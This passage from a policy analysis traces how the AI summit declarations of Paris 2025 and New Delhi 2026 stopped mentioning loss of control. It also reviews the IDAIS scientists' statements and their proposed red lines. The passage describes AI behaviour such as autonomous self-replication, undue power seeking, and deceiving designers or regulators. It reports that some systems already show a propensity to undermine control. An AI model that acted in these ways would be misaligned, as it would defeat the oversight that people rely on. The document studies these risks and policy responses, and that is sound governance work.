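The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took up the question of thresholds after the summit. It ran a public consultation and a survey of 166 experts between August and October 2024. The OECD's *Seeking your views* asked the public, among other things, whether the computing power used in training was a suitable basis for a threshold, and what should be required of systems that exceed one. On 7 February 2025, just before the main days of the French summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held an expert panel on the subject in Paris. Governments arrived at the summit with no agreed thresholds. Six months later, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the report on the OECD exercise, still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

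The French hosts of the Paris summit had other priorities. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the official programme included no follow-up from the companies that had signed in Seoul. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had to use hotels around the city for presentations on company frameworks. In the summit's statement, governments merely "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier meetings.

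The companies did more than the governments, though late and unevenly. The Midas Project judged that six of the original 16 had met every part of the commitment by the February deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that four more had partly complied and six had fallen short. The best grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework and eight did not, including all three Chinese companies. Of those eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

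Not every company framework contains thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's comparison of 12 company policies, of which nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category in February 2026.

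The promise to stop has also weakened. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the findings and noted that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI. In a parliamentary answer of July 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British government had said it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements".

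Anterola and colleagues propose a way to arrive at common minimum thresholds, roughly the task that ministers had set themselves in 2024. Their proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, the three categories that the main companies track. They include loss of control only as a risk that automated research could make worse, so even this proposal has no separate threshold for a system that evades human oversight.

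## The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026

After Seoul, the summits grew much larger and their declarations stopped mentioning loss of control. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Neither declaration includes even a general call for human oversight, so both count as "silent". The Paris statement still refers to safety in general terms, but the New Delhi Declaration does not use the word.

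### What remained of safety in Paris

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* uses the word "safe" twice, both times in a list of adjectives, and does not specify what AI should be safe from. One of its six priorities, in the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

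The Paris statement uses the word "safety" four times. One use is in a long list of topics for "global reflection", alongside sustainable development, gender equality and intellectual property. The other three are in a three-sentence paragraph where the governments write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. Information integrity is roughly whether people can trust what they read and watch, so the one risk the statement names is mostly a matter of misuse.

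The Paris statement commends the Bletchley summit for advancing cooperation. A government could agree with that without accepting anything in the Bletchley Declaration, so the commendation is at most weak evidence that governments still recognized the declaration's "issues of control". The closest the statement comes to a practical safety measure is the word "audit", in a list of areas that a new platform for public-interest AI would support.

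Transformer published a leaked draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January, which gave critics time to object. The final text matches the draft almost word for word, and the safety paragraph is unchanged despite the complaints. EU member states approved the statement on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU, four days before the summit opened.

### What remained in New Delhi

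The New Delhi Declaration has seven parts, one for each of the summit's themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Only the part on "Secure and Trusted AI" deals with what might go wrong, and it is three sentences long in the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

The first sentence presents secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a way to build trust and maximise benefits. In the second, the governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This is even vaguer than Bletchley's wording, because an "aspect", unlike an "issue", need not be a problem, and "potential" leaves open whether there are any. "Security" is also usually narrower than "safety". It suggests protection against attackers, such as thieves who steal a model, whereas safety also covers harm a system causes without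 being attacked.

The same sentence lists what the governments consider important: security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The governments do not promise to do any of it themselves. The list puts measures led by companies before policy frameworks, and there is no equivalent of the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

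The third sentence concerns the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the planned collection as a repository of technical safety resources, including evaluation tools and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It could include a test for whether a model evades oversight, but the governments did not ask for one.

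The part on "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency" sounds as if it might cover AI failures, but it is mainly about energy and infrastructure.

| Words in the text | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" or "safety" | 6 | 0 |
| "secure" or "security" | 2 | 4 |
| "trust", "trusted", "trustworthy" and similar | 4 | 5 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 1 | 0 |
| "control" or "oversight" | 0 | 0 |
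| "governance" | 5 | 0 |
| "inclusive" | 4 | 0 |

(The counts leave out the titles and the lists of endorsers.)

Some news coverage overstated how much concern the New Delhi Declaration expresses about AI risks. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, describes a "cautious tone" on safety risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither misinformation nor pathogens.

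### When the word "safety" disappeared

The declaration's wording was settled before delegates arrived in New Delhi. Its security passage is the same in the final text as in the draft that EU delegations received on 13 February, the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), and in the Council's copy of 10 February. The changes made elsewhere after 13 February were trivial: "complimentarily" became "complementarity", "work to fostering" became "work to foster", a comma was added and the blanks were dealt with. So India probably published the declaration a day late for the reason its government gave, which was that it wanted more signatures.

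The important changes came earlier. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that the Trusted AI Commons began as the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during the negotiations. Two headings changed as well. The working groups that prepared the summit dealt with "safe and trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The declaration changed these to "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

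The working group was still using its original name on 11 December 2025, when it held an official event, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025). By 10 February 2026, the declaration's first heading had "Secure" in place of "Safe".

DGA Group attributes the softening to "external pressure" but does not say who applied it, and no published draft shows who asked for the changes. The United States is the obvious candidate because its delegation criticised both safety and equity at the summit, but the Indian hosts also had their own reasons for not putting risk first.

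### From safety to action to impact

South Korea had already dropped "Safety" from the summit's name in 2024, when the AI Safety Summit became the AI Seoul Summit. France called its summit the AI Action Summit, and India chose the name AI Impact Summit.

French organisers hoped the summit would boost investment in European AI, as the Associated Press reported in Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity to companies that needed power for data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". France also wanted a broader agenda, and Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) noted that it included climate, income inequality and bias.

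The organisers kept some focus on safety. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, lists "Trust in AI" among the summit's themes, with the aim of building that trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security. Macron also told the summit that AI needed rules. But Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer. She was wrong that there was no evidence, because experiments had already found models behaving deceptively, and the first full International AI Safety Report had just come out. Researchers could still reasonably dispute how strong the evidence was in early 2025.

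India emphasized development. It was the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series, and it opened the event to about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the changed agenda to a widespread desire to share in AI and a fear of being shut out by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. India also wanted investment, and its government expected more than $200 billion over two years.

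Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, defended the agenda in the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He argued that existential risk is a fine topic for countries that do not rely on AI for basic services. In poorer countries, he said, AI could improve health care, schooling and government services, and he thought it would be wrong to open discussions of AI there with a "0.0001 percent existential risk".

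Ravindran's argument about priorities is a good one, since a health minister with too few doctors has a strong reason to ask first what AI can do for patients. But the number has no source, and the UN scientific panel, which he has since joined, gives no probability for loss of control. His argument is also a better explanation for a host putting risk lower on the agenda than for governments leaving it out of a seven-part declaration.

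Ravindran also denied that the summit had neglected safety, and estimated that more than 60% of its events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is too broad to settle the question, since it would include a session on cheaper computing power. His better evidence is a guidance note on AI governance that his group produced and 22 countries endorsed. The note sets out issues for a national policy to address. He said that almost none of its supporters would have backed it if it had been prescriptive.

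People in New Delhi talked a great deal about control, but they usually meant control over the supply of AI. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He feared that a foreign provider would switch a system off. A hospital could avoid that problem by owning its AI, but its staff might still be unable to stop the system.

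### Why the United States and Britain declined in Paris

On the second day in Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance told the other leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which he noted had been the title of an earlier conference. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

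The United States did not give its reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. Vance's speech does little to explain the refusal, because the Paris statement contains hardly anything about safety to object to. Its passages on other subjects are more likely reasons. The governments wrote about diversity and inclusion, and Transformer had asked before the summit whether the Trump administration could accept that. They also reaffirmed their support for two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, singled out the Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear". His remark is the best available clue to what Washington disliked in the Paris statement, although he was not discussing that statement.

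Britain said nearly the opposite, that the statement did too little. A government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The government agreed with much of the text, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

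The complaint about national security has some basis. A footnote in the Council of the EU's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI. But according to the footnote, previous summits took the same approach, and Britain hosted the first of them.

Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it hard to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

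Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 makes its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris less convincing. The declaration mentions neither global governance nor national security, so Britain's stated objections to the Paris statement apply at least as well to the New Delhi text. Arguably, a text that never mentions governance can't be unclear about it, but Britain also took the same side as the United States both times.

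### Why the United States endorsed New Delhi

Kratsios led the American delegation to New Delhi and said in a speech there on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The next day, India published the declaration, which listed the United States as an endorser.

The contradiction is smaller than it seems because the declaration creates no global governance. It sets no rules, creates no new regulator, and leaves out the UN projects from the Paris text. The governments promise to respect "national sovereignty" and "national laws". They also favor industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation, a position close to the one in Kratsios's speech. Brookings concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

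The United States also had reasons to please India, the host. The two countries signed a separate declaration that Friday, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, and Kratsios used much of his speech to offer American AI exports to the governments in the room. The United States had little to lose by endorsing India's declaration, and a refusal would have been awkward.

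Kratsios did not explain the endorsement in his speech. He advised countries against international efforts that are "purely symbolic", which is how critics of the declaration would describe it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the US signature shows "what kind of agenda it is: one that is AI-industry approved".

His speech also shows that the United States was unlikely to accept a passage on loss of control. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy. He warned instead that people would use AI for "tyrannical control" in the name of safety. In his account, the threat comes from governments and bureaucracies that use AI as a tool.

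He welcomed the move from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the new names were not "much more than cosmetic". The change seems to have been more than that, since by the time he spoke the declaration no longer referred to safety, risk or governance.

### How scientists and companies reacted

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose definition of loss of control appears above, called the Paris summit's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute correctly complained that the leaked draft "fails to even mention these risks", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*.

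Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. Company heads rarely complain that governments pay too little attention to the dangers of their products. Amodei expected AI to reach human level by 2027 and was almost certain it would by 2030. If he is right, a year of vague statements is a serious loss of time.

Loss of human control was discussed in Paris, but away from the main stage. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that some side events concentrated on it. RUSI noted that the organisers put the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room.

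The same thing happened in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them. DGA Group found that the topic came up often at side events but was largely absent from the leaders' public discussions. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had warned against treating safety as one theme among seven, because the other six depend on it.

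On the main stage, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he expected artificial general intelligence within five years, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Leading AI companies made much more modest commitments at the summit. They agreed to publish data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages. Perrigo found no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. The signatories included Anthropic, whose chief executive had criticised governments in Paris for their lack of urgency. Ravindran recalled that two unnamed companies declined to sign.

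Russell was milder this time. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any at all, but he still wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the Paris text in *Expert Comment* as a move away from talk of "AI safety" that centred on existential threats. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and doubted that any Western summit would have used it. Both are good arguments for including other subjects, but governments did not have to drop issues of control to do so, since the Bletchley Declaration had covered them alongside bias and privacy.

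### Whether a broader text won more countries

India's government presented the number of endorsers as its main success. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, said on 20 February that Paris had ended with about 60 signatories while New Delhi had already passed 70, according to Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The next evening, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, gave a total of 88.

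Reported totals then ranged from 86 to 91, for two reasons. Some reports counted only countries, while others included the two organisations on the list, the EU and IFAD (a UN fund for agriculture). The number of countries also rose after the announcement. The Indian embassy's undated list has 87 countries, and EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, reported 89. By 12 March, Brookings was using the total of 91.

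| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2026 | over 70 | not given | not given | Deccan Herald |
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 | Free Malaysia Today for the countries, News On AIR for the total |
| Undated list | 87 | 2 | 89 | Embassy of India, Belgrade |
| By 12 March 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 | EnterpriseAM for the countries, Brookings for the total |

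The Paris statement also gained signatories. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. By 13 February 2025 the number of countries had reached 61, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025).

A wide range of countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including both Russia and Ukraine and both Israel and Iran. China endorsed both declarations, although it was almost absent from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

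The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, another consultancy's analysis, credits the declaration's voluntary frameworks with making it easier for such different countries to take part. After Paris, Jessica Galissaire, who was familiar with this kind of diplomacy, had told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

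The mild wording probably helped to win signatures, above all that of the United States. It is much less clear that governments had to leave out loss of control to get them. Every country that attended Bletchley, including the United States and China, endorsed a text that mentioned "unintended issues of control". The Paris text had nothing on the subject, yet only about 60 countries signed it at a summit with participants from more than 100, and the United States and Britain did not. Bletchley's list was short mainly because the British had invited so few countries. The American government had changed since Bletchley, so a sentence on control might have kept the United States from signing in 2026. But the published drafts contain no such sentence, and there is no public record of any government refusing one in New Delhi.

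## The statements of the IDAIS scientists

A small group of Chinese and Western scientists has issued five joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since October 2023. All five name the risk of losing control of AI and so count as "named". Over the same period, the summit declarations said less and less about that risk.

| Statement | Words on losing control | Main demands |
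|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | AI "may escape human control altogether" | Registration, audits and shutdown procedures |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "misuse and loss of control" | Five red lines, enforced through market access |
| Venice, September 2024 | "Loss of human control" could be catastrophic | Emergency plans, safety cases and verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Future AI may "escape our control", and some systems already undermine it | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines and safe-by-design research |
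| London, April 2026 | "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems" | Defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### Who takes part and how they agree on a text

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, first signed one of the statements in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before the dialogues began.

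FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series with local partners, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

A dialogue lasts two to four days, and the scientists usually write their statement before meeting policymakers. In Beijing they spent the first day on research and regulation and finished with a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They followed a similar order in Venice. The IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, describes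 discussions that end in a "consensus statement" but not how the participants settle disagreements. The lists of signatories do not show whether anyone declined to sign.

The site lists 19 signatories for Ditchley, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. Not all of them are scientists. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day and signed its statement. Officials from Singapore and employees of ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Anthropic have also signed, as did two people from a think tank affiliated with the Chinese state in Shanghai.

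### Ditchley, October 2023

The scientists published their first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. By then EU member states had approved the Bletchley text, so the statement came too late to change it.

*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) gives the full text of the statement, which warns of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". That wording describes a loss of control without using the phrase. The Seoul ministers' "evade human oversight" is weaker, since a system could evade oversight only briefly.

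The statement's opening line calls for action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". "Uncontrolled" here means that the industry is unregulated, though it is easy to misread as meaning that people cannot stop an AI system.

The scientists added that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". This is the closest they came to describing passive loss of control, which results from delegation. The idea does not appear again in the Beijing, Venice or London statements.

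The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English. Where the English gives the scientists' belief that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", the Chinese has "will" (将) instead of "may". This could easily be a translator's choice, but the scientists signed both versions.

They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres and have independent auditors examine frontier developers. They also wanted red lines, meaning limits that no AI system may cross. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. During training and before deployment, developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross the lines. "If they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop," Russell said. The scientists also asked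 leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They did not say at Ditchley where the red lines should be.

### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributed possible catastrophe to both "misuse and loss of control". It set out five red lines but did not sort them by cause. The World Economic Forum (2025) drew a similar distinction, between harmful uses of AI by people and harmful autonomous behaviour, and mentioned the Beijing statement as a forerunner. The last column of the table below applies the Forum's distinction.

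| Red line | What no AI system should do | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Loss of control |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Loss of control |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Both |
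| Deception | Be able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other four | Mainly loss of control |

The line on replication also covers a system that builds a new one of similar or greater ability. A human must both approve and assist, so a developer who let a model train its successor but gave it no help would cross the line. Two months later, the Seoul ministers expressed concern about replication only where it lacked human "approval or permission".

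Power seeking is harder to test for because of the word "unduly". An AI agent that requests more computing time to finish its assigned work is increasing its power a little, and the statement gives no way to tell when such an increase becomes undue. The line closely resembles the clause that governments had cut from the Bletchley draft.

A perfectly obedient chatbot could cross the line on weapons by helping a malicious user. The line on cyberattacks covers both misuse and loss of control, because a criminal might order an attack or an AI system might start one that nobody wanted.

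The red line on deception protects the other four, because a model that can hide its capabilities may pass tests for them when it should not. The scientists defined deception narrowly, though, so a model that regularly lies to its users about train times does not cross any of the red lines.

Three of the five red lines are about what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them without misbehaving. This makes them very strict, but easier to check than rules about intentions.

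To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that countries admit AI products only from places whose domestic rules had passed an international audit against a global standard. Developers would have to use tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" to show that their systems were safe. No government had agreed to anything like this. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement, but that is the hosts' impression of a private meeting.

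### Venice, September 2024

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says in one sentence that "loss of human control or malicious use" of AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It doesn't explain how control would be lost. Nearly all of the text is about what states should do about the danger.

The scientists first proposed measures for emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", presumably signs of danger that would trigger a response.

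Under the safety assurance framework, governments and experts set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing is enough for a model below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it has to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors check the case, and a state could forbid further training until experts approve it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case did not cover. This is far more demanding than the Seoul commitments, under which each company judges its own model.

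The scientists also wanted research on verification, meaning ways for a state to check what a developer or another state claims about its AI without learning its secrets. They suggested audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. A treaty on AI would otherwise depend on trust, and China and the United States have little trust in each other.

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang called the IDAIS statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. This is weak evidence of influence because he helped found the series and named no law or policy that drew on it.

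### Shanghai, July 2025

Until 2025, the scientists described loss of control as a future possibility. In Shanghai that year, they wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted the change in its *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, and interpreted it as a sign of greater urgency.

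The sentence does not use "may" or "could". Its wording is close to the Seoul ministers' "capability or propensity", but with "and" in place of "or". The scientists reported that the same systems had both of the things the ministers had said might be dangerous.

The scientists did not claim that anyone had lost control. A model caught trying to deceive its testers has shown a propensity to undermine control, but the testers still have control. The scientists hedged again on the larger danger, saying there was growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". According to the IDAIS site, the statement supports its claim about present systems with several examples and case studies of deception. This is an improvement on the Venice statement because a reader who doubts the claim can look up the experiments.

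The scientists wanted developers to be required to test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. They called on countries to agree on red lines, with compliance that outsiders can verify, and on an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe later. Concordia AI found that much of this repeated earlier statements, which is true of the first two demands. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* overstated the novelty of the Shanghai statement when it described it as "the first global call" to keep AI under human control, since the Ditchley signatories had already written that "sufficient human control needs to be ensured".

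### London, April 2026

A fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the statement in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The statement is mostly about misuse. The scientists expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought that some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Near the end, they presented the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning for "the broader set of risks ahead", including loss of control, which they mentioned nowhere else.

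In Shanghai, the scientists said there was already evidence of early signs of loss of control. Nine months later, in London, they treated cyberattacks as the present emergency and loss of control as a future risk. The series therefore did not move steadily from treating loss of control as a future concern to treating it as a present one. The two positions are compatible, because early signs can appear long before control is lost, but an official who read only the London statement would think that loss of control was a fairly distant concern.

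The London statement is also hard to reconcile with the Beijing red lines. In 2024 the scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. In 2026 they wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. This suggests that AI had crossed that red line or come very close to it. The Ditchley statement had called for immediate shutdown if a red line was crossed. The London statement does not mention red lines. Its milder proposal is for thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, with early access for people who defend computer systems. The scientists did not explain the change. Perhaps they thought shutdown had become unrealistic, or that defenders needed the same models.

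The scientists had become firmer in one respect. They wanted the thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and the Seoul summit had produced only voluntary commitments.

London was still the latest dialogue when Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) appeared in June.

### Three broader appeals

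Several of the same scientists have also signed appeals with far more signatories. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023 to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TechYes reports that the organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories.

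The most alarming text counts as "silent" because it doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Someone could sign it whether they feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus or feared only machines that nobody could switch off.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 counts as "described". It cites many experts who expect "meaningful human control" over AI to get harder within a few years. But it states outright that some advanced systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", much as the Shanghai scientists had written two months earlier. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Yao, Hinton and Bengio signed the call.

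The appeal asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that it would probably change little, largely because of American opposition. The head of the American delegation in New Delhi bore this out five months later by rejecting global governance of AI altogether. By September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect were asking for something narrower. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Beijing scientists' first red line had already covered this.

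The third appeal, which goes furthest, is the Future of Life Institute's call of 22 October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the appeal lists loss of human control among the risks, so it counts as "named". Control is also one of the conditions for lifting the ban, which gives it more weight than in any of the state texts so far. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the target as artificial general intelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence and made the demand sound even wider than it was.

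In March 2026, Bengio and Russell also signed a declaration from The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen. It named three areas for urgent action (peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment) and did not include loss of control among them.

### Whether the signatories represent the field

The obvious objection to all these statements is that the signatories are self-selected. The IDAIS hosts invite people who care about extreme risks, and their agreement is published as a consensus. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence and signed none of the four.

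Surveys are a better guide to the field, because the people who run them write to researchers whatever their views.

| Survey | When | Respondents | Main result on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | 480, of whom 327 were in the target group of active language-technology researchers | 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century |
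| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction |
| Field | Published in 2025 | 111 AI experts | 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

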